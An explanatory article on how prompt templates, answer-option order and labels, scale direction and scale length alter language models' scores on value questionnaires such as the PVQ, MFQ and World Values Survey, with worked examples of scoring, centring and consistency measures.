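# How Prompt Wording and Answer Format Change Language Models' Scores on Value Questionnaires

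## How is a value questionnaire given to a language model?

Psychologists and sociologists use value questionnaires, which are sets of questions or statements, to infer what matters to a person, such as caring for others, tradition, wealth or independence. In the 2020s researchers began to give these questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text by choosing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The researchers convert each model's answers into a set of scores, called a value profile, and compare it with the profiles of people, countries or other models.

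People who take a value questionnaire get a form whose wording and answer boxes were settled and tested years ago. To give the same questionnaire to a language model, each research team has to turn the form into a text prompt, and small choices in how they do this can change the model's scores.

Take an item from the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which respondents rate how much a described person is like them. Two teams might put it to the same model in these two forms:

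| | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Rate how much this person is like you. | You are taking part in a survey. How similar are you to this person? |
| Item | It is important to her to have a good time. | It is important to her to have a good time. |
| Options | 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) | A: very much like me; B: like me; C: somewhat like me; D: a little like me; E: not like me; F: not like me at all |
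| Demanded answer | One number and nothing else | A short justification, then one letter |

A 6 under Template 1 means the same as an A under Template 2, but the templates (the fixed text around an item) differ in several ways. They use different symbols, start from opposite ends of the scale, and only one labels the middle points. Template 2 also gives the model a role and makes it reason before it answers. If the model answers 5 under Template 1 and D, which is worth 3, under Template 2, a reader cannot tell from the two answers alone which difference produced the gap.

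### The instruments and their scores

The PVQ is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible, while opposite values, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), conflict. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the versions in use. The 21-item and 40-item questionnaires yield scores for ten values. The 57-item PVQ-RR can be scored for the same ten or for a finer set of nineteen, each measured by three items. It also shortens each portrait from two sentences to one, because a two-sentence portrait may describe two things at once.

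Each PVQ item describes a person, and respondents judge how much that person is like them. The researcher infers their values from these judgements, without asking them to rate the importance of any named value. Schwartz assumes that people can make these judgements even if they have never put their own values into words. A researcher who gives the PVQ to a model extends this assumption from people to the model.

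The answer scale has six points, each with a verbal label, and four of the six express some degree of likeness. Schwartz gave the "like me" side finer steps because respondents in pretests used it more often. The numbers attached to the labels vary. In the PVQ-RR, a 6 means "very much like me". In the 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses, a 1 means "very much like me", according to the German social-science institute GESIS, which advises researchers to invert the answers before they compute anything. Schwartz's own comparison table gives the scale as 0 to 6. If a paper on a language model reports "the PVQ scale" without the numbers and labels, it is therefore unclear which number stands for which answer.

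Each value score is the mean of the items for that value. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items of one score agree, on a scale up to 1. In people, it averages .57 for the ten values in the 21-item version and .77 in the PVQ-RR. Most scores in the 21-item version use only two items, so one odd answer has a large effect on the score.

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ) of Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) is based on a different theory and gives scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It has 30 scored items in two halves. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is to their judgments of right and wrong, from "not at all relevant" to "extremely relevant". In the second half, they read moral statements, such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", and answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly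 agree", on a scale with three points for disagreement, three for agreement and no midpoint. Each foundation's score adds up three relevance ratings and three agreement ratings.

Mixing relevance and judgment items affects human responses to the MFQ. *Measuring Morality*, which examines the questionnaire's structure across several samples, recommends a statistical model with factors for relevance and judgment as well as for the foundations. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) report in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* that the items for a single foundation often have internal consistency below the usual threshold of .70, especially outside Western, educated and rich populations. They developed a successor, the MFQ-2, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The original is still widely used with language models.

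Studies also score the MFQ on different scales. The 2008 form numbers the answers 0 to 5 and adds up the six answers for each foundation, so foundation scores range from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care and 12.6 on purity. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, which uses a Polish translation, numbers the same answers 1 to 6 and averages them. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) numbers them 1 to 6 and adds them up, so scores range from 6 to 36. Its sample of 1,282 Norwegians averages 26.7 on care. Subtracting the six points added by numbering from 1 instead of 0 gives 20.7, close to the moderate Americans' 20.2.

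The World Values Survey (WVS) is a social survey rather than a psychological test. Interviewers have put its questions on family, religion, politics and work to national samples since 1981, and the Integrated Values Survey (IVS) merges it with the European Values Study. The answer scales vary. Many questions run from 1 to 10, others from 1 to 4, and a low number often means strong endorsement. The survey has no key for turning all the answers into one set of value scores, so researchers compare a model's answers with those of a country's population. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) rescales every answer to run from 0 to 1 and averages the squared differences from the national means. It separately compares how the answers spread over the options. Researchers who use the IVS often reduce ten questions to two coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel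 cultural map instead.

### From item text to score

Studying a model's values with a questionnaire takes several steps, and at each one the researcher has to choose something that is already fixed in the version for people.

Researchers usually change the item text. The PVQ has a male and a female version, so a researcher must decide whether the model reads about "him" or "her". Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, used each version in half of their runs. Libovický dropped WVS questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably refuse, and made others less personal, replacing "your life" with "human life". He then had the remaining 143 questions translated into German and Czech. The rewording keeps the model answering, but asking people what matters in human life is not quite the same as asking what matters in their own.

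Respondents to the paper PVQ-RR follow instructions to read each description, think about how much the person is or is not like them, and tick a box. Rozen and colleagues shortened these instructions to a request to rate the likeness from 1 to 6 "without elaborating on your reasoning". No human form contains that phrase, which they added so that the models would return only scores. Their prompt also labels only the two ends of the scale, whereas the paper form labels all six points.

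Most chat models accept a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to set the model's role or rules. Researchers can leave it empty, put the survey instructions there, or use it to describe a respondent for the model to play. Andersen and Dichas put the general MFQ instruction in the system prompt and sent each item with its answer scale as the user's message. This let them add a description of a Norwegian respondent without changing the wording of the item.

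Researchers have the most choice in how they present the answer options. They can label the options with digits or letters or use phrases alone, list them in ascending or descending order, name every point on the scale or only the ends, and include or leave out an option for not answering. The European Social Survey accepts "don't know", but neither template at the start of this section does, which forces a model to give an opinion when it might otherwise have declined.

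The prompt can ask for a number alone or for a justification followed by a number. Libovický tried both, telling the model in one version to name a number "and nothing else" and in the other to justify its answer step by step first. The last few characters of the prompt can also matter. Andersen and Dichas ended their prompts with "Svar:", Norwegian for "Answer:", because without it NorMistral-7B, a Norwegian model with 7 billion parameters, answered "1" to almost every item.

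Next, the researcher decides how many items the model sees at once. Rozen and colleagues put all 57 PVQ-RR items into one prompt, and Libovický ran his whole questionnaire in one conversation, so each answer could depend on those before it. Both treat one session as equivalent to one human respondent. Andersen and Dichas opened a fresh conversation for every item. This keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones, but because no two answers come from the same session, the researchers cannot tell whether a model that rates care highly also tends to rate fairness highly. Rozen and colleagues repeated part of their study with the items in sequence, using Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Agreement with the human ranking of values changed significantly in some conditions but not in others, and neither method matched people better overall.

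Decoding turns the model's probabilities into an answer. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the answer can differ between runs. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. Libovický tabulated 25 earlier studies that gave surveys to language models. Seven sampled one answer per question, eight sampled between five and a hundred, three used greedy decoding, and five read the probabilities of the options without generating text. One kept the ten most likely tokens, and one did not specify its method. Libovický marked the sampling procedure with a question mark for seven of the 25.

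If the model generates text, a program must find the answer in it. This step fails more often than published profiles suggest. Andersen and Dichas first searched the output for a digit, but their NorMistral models wrote Norwegian prose and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mostly repeated one number. They therefore switched to the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6, one of several readout methods (ways of taking an answer from the model). When they listed all 32 questions in a single prompt, three Qwen models produced no usable answers. Gemma 4-E4B, a small Google model, produced 27 usable answers with the scale in its usual direction and 19 with the scale reversed. These models have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so their failures are weak evidence of how often the large commercial systems of 2026 break format, but they show that a profile may be based on only the items a program could read.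 Rozen and colleagues had the same problem with Gemma 2 27B in one condition and excluded that condition.

A number parsed from a model's output may not be an answer to the question. The MFQ includes two unscored items to catch careless respondents, who should give a low relevance rating to whether someone was good at maths and agree that it is better to do good than bad. Andersen and Dichas excluded any model whose probability of passing both fell below the 92.2% pass rate of their human sample. Three of six models failed. They answered near the middle of the scale whatever the item said, which put their foundation scores close to the Norwegian averages and would have made them look unusually human-like to anyone who saw only the scores.

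The last step is scoring. If the form numbers its scale from the "like me" end, the researcher has to reverse the answers, and a mistake here reverses the order of the values in the profile. Scoring the PVQ then takes one more calculation.

### Centring, with an example

Some respondents give high ratings to everything. To compare their priorities with those of respondents who give lower ratings overall, researchers centre the scores by subtracting each respondent's mean rating over all items from their mean rating for each value. A positive centred score means that the respondent rates that value above their own average.

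Here is an invented respondent to a shortened PVQ that has two items for each of four values. An answer of 6 means "very much like me".

| Value | Ratings | Raw mean | Centred | Centred, +1 on all items | Centred, +1 on security and power only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5, 5 | 5.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Self-direction | 5, 4 | 4.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Security | 3, 3 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
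| Power | 2, 1 | 1.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Mean over all items | | 3.5 | | | |

If a new template makes the model rate every item one point higher, each raw mean rises by 1 and the overall mean rises from 3.5 to 4.5. Centring subtracts the overall mean from each raw mean, so the centred scores do not change.

Now suppose the template raises the ratings on only the four items for security and power. The overall mean rises to 4.0, and every centred score changes, even the one for benevolence, whose ratings stayed the same. A centred score changes by the average shift on that value's items minus the average shift over all items, which is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for benevolence and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for power. A reader who sees only the centred scores might conclude that the model had come to care less about others.

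The scale's upper limit can make a template raise some ratings more than others, even if it pushes them all equally. If the template pushes every rating up by two points, the two benevolence ratings and one of the self-direction ratings stop at 6, while the ratings for security and power rise by the full two points. The centred score for benevolence then falls from +1.5 to about +0.9. Centring also doesn't correct for a scale read backwards. If the researcher forgets to invert the answers, each rating *r* becomes 7 − *r* and each centred score changes sign, so power gets the highest score, at +2.0.

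Psychologists disagree about whether to centre the ratings, which removes each respondent's mean rating. Schwartz argues that people act on trade-offs between values, so scores should reflect each value's relative importance. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, answer that someone who rates all values highly may be more guided by values than someone who rates them all low. In five samples, the mean rating correlated at .978 or more with the first principal component of the ten value scores, the single dimension along which respondents differ most, so centring discards a large part of the differences between people. Centring also changes what a correlation means. In a meta-analysis Borg and Bardi cite, power correlates with the personality trait of agreeableness at −.57 when the ratings are centred and at −.25 when they are not. GESIS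 recommends centred scores for comparing priorities and raw scores for studying how the values relate to one another, and Schwartz's scoring manual for the PVQ-RR makes a similar distinction between types of analysis.

The case for centring is stronger for a language model, because a tendency to rate everything highly may come only from the template. But the raw mean is worth reporting beside the centred profile because it shows this tendency. The MFQ's scoring instructions don't include centring. None of its scored items are reverse-keyed (meaning that agreement lowers the score) either, so a habit of agreeing raises the scores on all five foundations.

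### Perturbations, and two ways to count changed answers

Researchers test how much a profile depends on the template by changing the template and giving the questionnaire again. A perturbation is a change to the prompt that is intended to preserve the question's meaning. Andersen and Dichas used four conditions, presenting the items either one per prompt or all together, each with the scale running upwards or downwards. When the scale ran downwards, they converted each digit *d* back to 7 − *d* before scoring. An attentive person would give the same answers in all four conditions, and also if letters replaced the numbers, a line break were added, or the options were reordered. If a model's answers change under such perturbations, something other than the content of the items is affecting them.

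Other changes may alter the question. If "somewhat like me" becomes "moderately like me", a careful respondent could reasonably change a rating. A stern or friendly tone suggests what kind of answer the asker would welcome. Assigning a role alters the question further. When Rozen and colleagues asked models to answer as a person who values obeying all rules and laws, a changed profile was the correct response. Many papers call all of these "prompt sensitivity", but a change of answer after relabelling the options is evidence that the measurement is unreliable, while a change after a new role may only show that the model followed instructions. Libovický's switch from "your life" to "human life" falls between these two cases.

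One simple measure of how often answers change is the consistency ratio, the share of prompt variants on which a model gives its most frequent answer to an item. Suppose a researcher uses ten prompt templates to ask a model how important family is in human life, with four answer options. If the model answers 1 seven times, 2 twice and 3 once, the ratio is 7/10, or 0.7.

If a model chose at random among four options, its most frequent answer across ten templates would appear about 4.2 times on average, so the chance level of the ratio is 0.42. The chance level is 0.53 with four templates and approaches 0.25 only as the number of templates grows. A ratio of 0.6 is thus barely above chance with four templates but well above chance with a hundred. A paper that reports the ratio therefore also has to report the number of templates.

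The mismatch rate is the share of items on which two sets of answers to the same items differ. The sets may come from two templates, or from two readout methods applied to one template. If a model answers 30 four-option items under two templates and its answer changes on 9, the mismatch rate is 0.3. Random answers would give an average rate of 0.75 on four-option items and 0.83 on the PVQ's six-point scale. The rate expected by chance is lower when a model picks one option more often than the others. If a model picks the first of four options 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, whatever the item, two sets of its answers will differ on only 48% of items on average.

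The consistency ratio and the mismatch rate do not add up to 1. In the family example, the consistency ratio is 0.7, and the probability that two templates picked at random from the ten disagree is 0.51. Both measures count a move from 5 to 6 on the PVQ the same as a move from 1 to 6, so neither shows how far the scores have shifted. A model that ignores the questions can also score well on both. Without its "Svar:" cue, NorMistral-7B answered "1" to nearly everything, which would have given it a consistency ratio close to 1 and a mismatch rate close to 0.

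## Which changes to the prompt move the answers most?

Ranking prompt changes by their effect requires testing them all on the same models and questions. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, did this for seven kinds of change, using chat-trained models from the open Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Three of their six datasets are objective, meaning each question has one correct answer. These are MMLU and ARC, which resemble school and university exams, and CulturalBench-Easy, which tests knowledge of cultures. The subjective datasets are the WVS, ValueBench (a collection of items from psychological questionnaires) and the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place a respondent on an economic and a social axis. They set the temperature to 0 so that any change in an answer would come from the prompt and not from sampling. They computed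 the consistency ratio for each item and averaged it.

| Perturbation | What changes | Objective | Subjective | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | Options reversed, rotated or swapped | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Format | Separators, spacing, capitals, layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Label substitution | Numbers, Roman numerals or other symbols replace A to D | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
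| Paraphrase | Instruction rewritten | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling noise | Small typing errors | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logical equivalent | Instruction in a logically equal form | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Lexical substitution | Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Across the seven rows, consistency averaged 0.849 on objective questions and 0.787 on subjective ones. Replacing words in the prompt with near-synonyms made little difference, and answers about values were almost as stable as answers to exam questions. Changing how the options appeared lowered consistency more, especially on subjective questions. Qwen's answers were more consistent than those of the other model families when the options moved.

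Kamal and colleagues name the model families but not the versions or sizes. They also do not report how many variants each category contains, so the consistency ratios in different rows are not strictly comparable. One table should give a test result for each dataset across all four families, but its figures match, to three decimal places, those that another table gives for Gemma alone.

### Is the option-order figure right?

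The lowest figure in the table, 0.328 for shuffled options, is also the most doubtful. Shuffling changes which option each letter stands for, so researchers have to match the letters back to their options before comparing answers. Kamal and colleagues say they did this after substituting labels. For shuffling, they say only that they tracked the correct answer "when one exists". Value questions have no correct answer, so it is unclear whether they matched the letters back for those questions.

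Two invented models illustrate what happens if the translation is missing. One always agrees with the statement, and the other always answers B, whatever B stands for.

| Options shown as A, B, C, D | Letter from the model that agrees | Option chosen by the model that answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree, agree, disagree, strongly disagree | B | Agree |
| Reversed: strongly disagree, disagree, agree, strongly agree | C | Disagree |
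| Rotated: agree, disagree, strongly disagree, strongly agree | A | Disagree |
| First and last swapped: strongly disagree, agree, disagree, strongly agree | B | Agree |

The agreeing model never changes its answer, yet comparing letters gives it a consistency of 0.5. If the researcher rotated "agree" through all four positions, its consistency would drop to 0.25. The model that ignores the options and always picks the same letter would get 1.0.

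The objective questions allow a check because their average consistency cannot be lower than their average accuracy. The most frequent answer to any question occurs at least as often as the correct one. If Kamal and colleagues compared the chosen options rather than their letters, a consistency of 0.485 means that their models got at most 48.5% of the shuffled exam questions right.

That would be a poor result even by the standards of 2023. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports MMLU scores for six models with the correct answers moved to each of the four positions in turn. Averaged over the positions, the models scored between about 50% and 67%. ARC is easier than MMLU. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scored 84% on ARC and 67% on MMLU. If 0.485 really measured changed answers, the four families in the 2026 study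 would have to average worse than all six of those older models, which is possible if the versions tested were very small. More likely, at least some of the comparisons used the displayed letters, but checking this would require the raw answers.

Errors of this kind do appear in published results. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) re-examines an audit that reported a large shift towards agreement, +1.29, in OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. The human answers to 13 reverse-keyed items were already reversed in the data, but the audit did not reverse the model's answers to those items. It also used an index that rises when a respondent follows the content of the items. With both errors corrected, the shift is 0.21 standard deviations.

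Without the option-order row, the remaining six rows average 0.91 on objective questions and 0.86 on subjective ones, and the gap between the two types shrinks by about a quarter, from 0.062 to 0.046. Format and labels become the most disruptive changes, at 0.743 and 0.771, and Kamal and colleagues do describe the translation for labels. Presentation therefore still affects these models' answers more than wording does. The label figure includes runs with rare Unicode symbols, which no survey team would use, so switching from letters to numbers probably disrupts answers less than 0.771 suggests.

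### A preference for a symbol or for a position

Although one figure is in doubt, other researchers translated the answers properly and still found order effects, and some worked out what causes them. The first option is usually labelled A, so a model that picks it too often may be biased towards either the letter or the position. Reordering the options cannot separate the two because A stays at the top, so the researcher has to move the letters as well.

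| Prompt | Model that agrees | Model that favours the letter A | Model that favours first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agree / B. Disagree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| A. Disagree / B. Agree | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| B. Agree / A. Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| B. Disagree / A. Agree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |

The model that favours a letter and the one that favours a place behave identically in the first two rows. They differ only in the last two, where B comes before A.

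Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on multiple-choice exam questions. For each answer letter, they computed a model's accuracy on the questions where that letter was correct, then took the standard deviation of these accuracies across letters. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B could label any option in the list, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. Most of this model's bias therefore came from the letters rather than the order of the options.

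That was the common pattern, but position also had an irregular effect. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA still showed a clear bias toward certain positions after the letters were removed. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on MMLU and ARC, which suggests that letter bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other out.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, studied survey questions, which have no correct answer to counteract a model's preference for a particular letter. They gave 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau. With the options in random order, an unbiased model would choose A as often as any other letter. All 43 models deviated substantially, and those with a few billion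 parameters or fewer deviated most.

In a follow-up on models without chat training, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomised letters and positions separately, as in the table above, and collected 3,000 responses for each question. Both biases appeared on most questions. The preference for a position was weaker in larger models, while the preference for a letter persisted at all sizes. The researchers suspected that small models preferred A because it so often begins an English sentence, and tested this by replacing B with I, which is also a common first word. The small models then preferred I. Less distinctive letters, such as R, S and N, reduced the label effect somewhat, but the position effect then increased, so changing the symbols does not solve the problem.

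Averaging each model's answers over all option orders removes both biases. After this averaging, the answers of models without chat training were spread almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues obtained very similar results with WVS items. Chat-trained models' answers did vary with the question, but they were still closer to an even spread than to the US census. These models date from 2019 to 2024, so new tests are needed to establish whether the finding holds for current ones.

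### Why value questions are more exposed

Zheng and colleagues describe the bias as a multiplication. The probability that a model gives a letter is proportional to its general liking for that letter times its belief in the option beside it:

P(letter) ∝ preference(letter) × belief(option)

Suppose that, based on content alone, a model gives the four answers to a value question probabilities of 35% for "strongly agree", 45% for "agree", 15% for "disagree" and 5% for "strongly disagree". Regardless of content, it gives the letters A to D probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. Each answer's score is the product of its two probabilities. In the normal order, "strongly agree" has the letter A and scores 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14, while "agree" has B and scores 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.11, so the model answers "strongly agree". In the reversed order, "agree" has C and scores 0.09, while "strongly agree" has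 D and scores 0.05. The model now answers "agree", although its probabilities based on content have not changed.

Letter preference is much less likely to change the model's answer to an exam question when the model knows the answer. If the model puts 90% of its belief on the correct option, that option gets 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 even with the least favoured letter. The other options share the remaining 10%, so none can get more than 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, even with the most favoured letter.

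Two studies support this. When Zheng and colleagues removed the estimated letter preference, the answers that changed were mostly ones the model had given with low confidence, and the new answer was typically among its original top two. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) first measures a model's belief in each option separately, then compares its answers when the options are presented in two different orders. The order mostly affected which of the few highest-ranked options the model chose.

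On an ordered scale, a model's two most likely answers are usually next to each other. If "like me" and "very much like me" are about equally likely, changing the prompt can easily switch the answer from one to the other, and much less easily to "not like me at all".

### Reversing a rating scale

The digits on a rating scale are a further problem because they have meanings of their own. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, reverses a scale by keeping the digits in place and swapping the labels, so "1: Very important" to "5: Not important" becomes "1: Not important" to "5: Very important". A model that tends to pick a certain digit or the last option, or that treats a higher number as "more", can then give the same digit with the opposite meaning. On the six-point PVQ scale, a model that answers 5 in both directions scores 5 on the original scale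 and, after conversion, 2 on the reversed one.

Andersen and Dichas found something similar in Qwen3-8B. The model's probability of passing both attention items was 99% with the MFQ scale in its usual direction and 30% with the scale reversed. They concluded that the model was responding to the position of the digit, not the words attached to it.

Two other models, Gemma 4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, passed in both directions, but their profiles still changed when the scale was reversed. Andersen and Dichas measured how far each profile lay from the Norwegian average, using a squared distance that gives less weight to differences common among Norwegians. Reversing the scale roughly halved this distance, from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen, so a study that used only the reversed scale would have found both models much closer to the Norwegian average. Andersen and Dichas could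 not tell which direction was nearer the truth, so they averaged the two. They note that averaging does not fully cancel the bias if it is stronger in one direction than in the other.

Reversal had a similar effect on Phi-3-mini. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), the model's mean answers under the two directions differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a full point on the PVQ. The study suggests that the model's small size may be one reason. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable mean difference for ratings of tweets, 1.05 on a five-point scale, with 71% of the answers within one point of each other. This test reversed the scale and rewrote the instruction together, so the difference cannot be attributed to reversal alone.

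### From changed answers to a changed profile

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's overall political position moves when the prompt changes in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*. They had seven open models answer the Political Compass Test in the role of 200,000 invented people, first with the original prompt and then with the options reordered or the prompt rephrased. The figures below show how far the average position moved, on axes that run from −10 to 10.

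| Model | Options reordered | Prompt rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.23 | 1.57 |

In all three large models, rephrasing moved the profile more than reordering did, the opposite of Kamal and colleagues' ranking. The smaller models were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored higher on overall stability under rephrasing (0.800) than under reordering (0.712). Large models were generally more stable than small ones when the order of the options changed, but not when the wording changed. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) also reports greater stability in larger models on WVS questions.

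The two rankings may conflict partly because they use different measures. Kamal and colleagues count every changed answer. Bernardelle and colleagues average over many statements and roles, so changes in opposite directions cancel out and only a shift in a shared direction remains. A new wording that makes all the statements sound slightly more acceptable could cause such a shift while changing few answers. The doubtful option-order figure may account for the rest. It isn't safe to say that option order always matters more than wording, especially for large models.

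Even trivial differences in wording can change the answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses between 6 and 20 paraphrases of each WVS item, and reports that models sometimes answered differently depending on whether "God" was capitalized or "organisation" was spelled with a z. Andersen and Dichas compared four versions of the cue at the end of their prompt, such as "Answer:" and "My answer is:". The foundation scores changed with the cue, but the order of the foundations mostly stayed the same. They checked this on only two small models, both of which had failed the attention items.

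The order of the questions can also matter if the model sees them all at once. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Google's Gemini answered a media-use survey in the role of 1,144 invented Koreans. Randomizing the question order raised average ratings on five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30. This is small compared with the effects of reversing a scale, but large enough to matter when a study compares groups that differ by a few tenths of a point.

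### When the new answer is next to the old one

An earlier test on the WVS shows that the size of each change matters a great deal. Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, put 249 WVS questions to six models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Vicuna. They wrote eight prompts for each question, varying the order of the prompt's parts, the numbering of the questions, the style of the options ("1: Trust completely" or "1 represents Trust completely") and the wording of the request for an answer. They kept the options in the same order.

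On 56.3% of the questions, at least one of the eight prompts led to an answer other than the most common one. On 68.1%, at least six prompts led to the most common answer, and on 95.5%, more than half of the answers fell on the most common option or the ones next to it. Liu and colleagues concluded that they could use the average over the eight prompts as the model's answer.

The 95.5% is less reassuring than it looks. Many WVS questions have only two options, which are always neighbours, so these questions pass automatically. On a four-option question, an inner option and its neighbours cover three of the four answers, and even a model that answered at random would pass more than half the time. The 56.3% probably overstates the effect of the prompts, because Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, where a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

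Still, the distinction between near and far changes is sound. On a PVQ value with three items, changing one answer from 5 to 6 raises the value score by 0.33. Changing it from 1 to 6 raises the score by 1.67, which would probably change the order of the model's values. Small changes in opposite directions also tend to cancel out when the researcher averages the items.

Small shifts add up when they go in the same direction. A prompt that raises the answer to each of the MFQ's six purity items by one point, the distance between neighbouring options, raises the purity score by six. In Andersen and Dichas's Norwegian sample, that would nearly erase the 6.7-point gap between the average scores for purity, the foundation respondents rate lowest, and care, one of the two they rate highest. Order and label effects are dangerous because the same preference for a digit or position acts on every item.

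### Newer commercial models

Almost all the results so far come from open models or from commercial models that are now years old. There is little evidence on how the order of the answer options affects the commercial models of 2025 and 2026.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including gpt-5, claude-sonnet-4-5 and gemini-2.5-pro. Each of its 224 scenarios offers two defensible courses of action, and the score is the share of choices that fall on one side of a value dimension, such as secular versus sacred. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale between conditions, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same across topics, decision roles, languages and temperatures.

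Didenko and colleagues kept the order of the options fixed after a pilot study found no substantial effect, though they acknowledge that the pilot's records lack its sample size, models and effect sizes. The choice matters because the option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 items they could classify automatically. A model with a mild preference for the second option would get a higher score throughout. That preference could be the same in every condition, so a stable ranking doesn't rule it out.

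They describe how to check for such a preference when no answer is correct. The researcher presents every item in both orders and pools the results. If the model has no preference for either position, each position should receive half of the choices, because each option has appeared once in each. The researcher also counts the items on which the chosen action changes with the order. Both checks work for any two-option value question, and Didenko and colleagues plan to run them on some of their models.

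*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) comes closest to answering this directly. It examines how models respond to pressure from a user, and it also tests order and labels. On its moral questions, the effects were mostly small. Changing the order of the options within a question made a detectable difference in 20 of 90 comparisons, and most of these involved one model, gpt-5-mini. That model moved 15.8 percentage points towards the option listed first when it restated its view in an open format, but 23.3 points towards the option listed last when it had to answer yes or no. Because the direction of the bias depended on the answer format, a correction estimated in one format would have made the bias worse in the other.

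## How does the construction of the rating scale change the scores?

Reversing a scale or relabelling its options keeps the same answers, but adding points, removing the midpoint, replacing words with numbers or rewording the labels changes them. Researchers have rarely tested these changes on value questionnaires, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks. No published study appears to have given a model the same PVQ or MFQ items on scales of different lengths.

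### More points or fewer

In the most systematic test, models rated texts rather than themselves. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which scored news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one respect. When only the number of points changed, a text's score moved by 0.098 on average, which would be about half a point on the PVQ. When they split the range into low, middle and high thirds, 18.2% of the texts changed category.

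Some of this movement comes from rounding. If a model places a text at 0.30, the nearest answer on a three-point scale is 0.5, while a 21-point scale lets it answer 0.30 exactly. If judgments were spread evenly over the range, rounding would move them by an average of 0.125 on the three-point scale and about 0.013 on the 21-point scale. Jo and colleagues compared scales that accept any number with scales that accept only whole numbers. Between the two, scores moved by 0.146 on the three-point range and by 0.078 on the 21-point range. Rounding could account for most of the movement on the three-point range but very little on the 21-point range. Chance may explain part of the rest, because the models sampled their answers.

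*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) asked three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters how far they agreed with statements about gender, on scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points. Some statements came from opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The number of points on the scale changed the answers more than the scale's direction did, and two-point scales gave results unlike all the others.

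Other statements concerned something that a short story had left open, such as whether a boy or a girl was bad at maths. The correct response was neutral, and the models gave it less often on longer scales. The scoring accounts for part of this decline, because Merzlyakova and colleagues counted both central options of a four-point scale as neutral, but only the exact midpoint of a nine-point scale. A model answering at random would therefore be right half the time on the four-point scale and 11% of the time on the nine-point scale.

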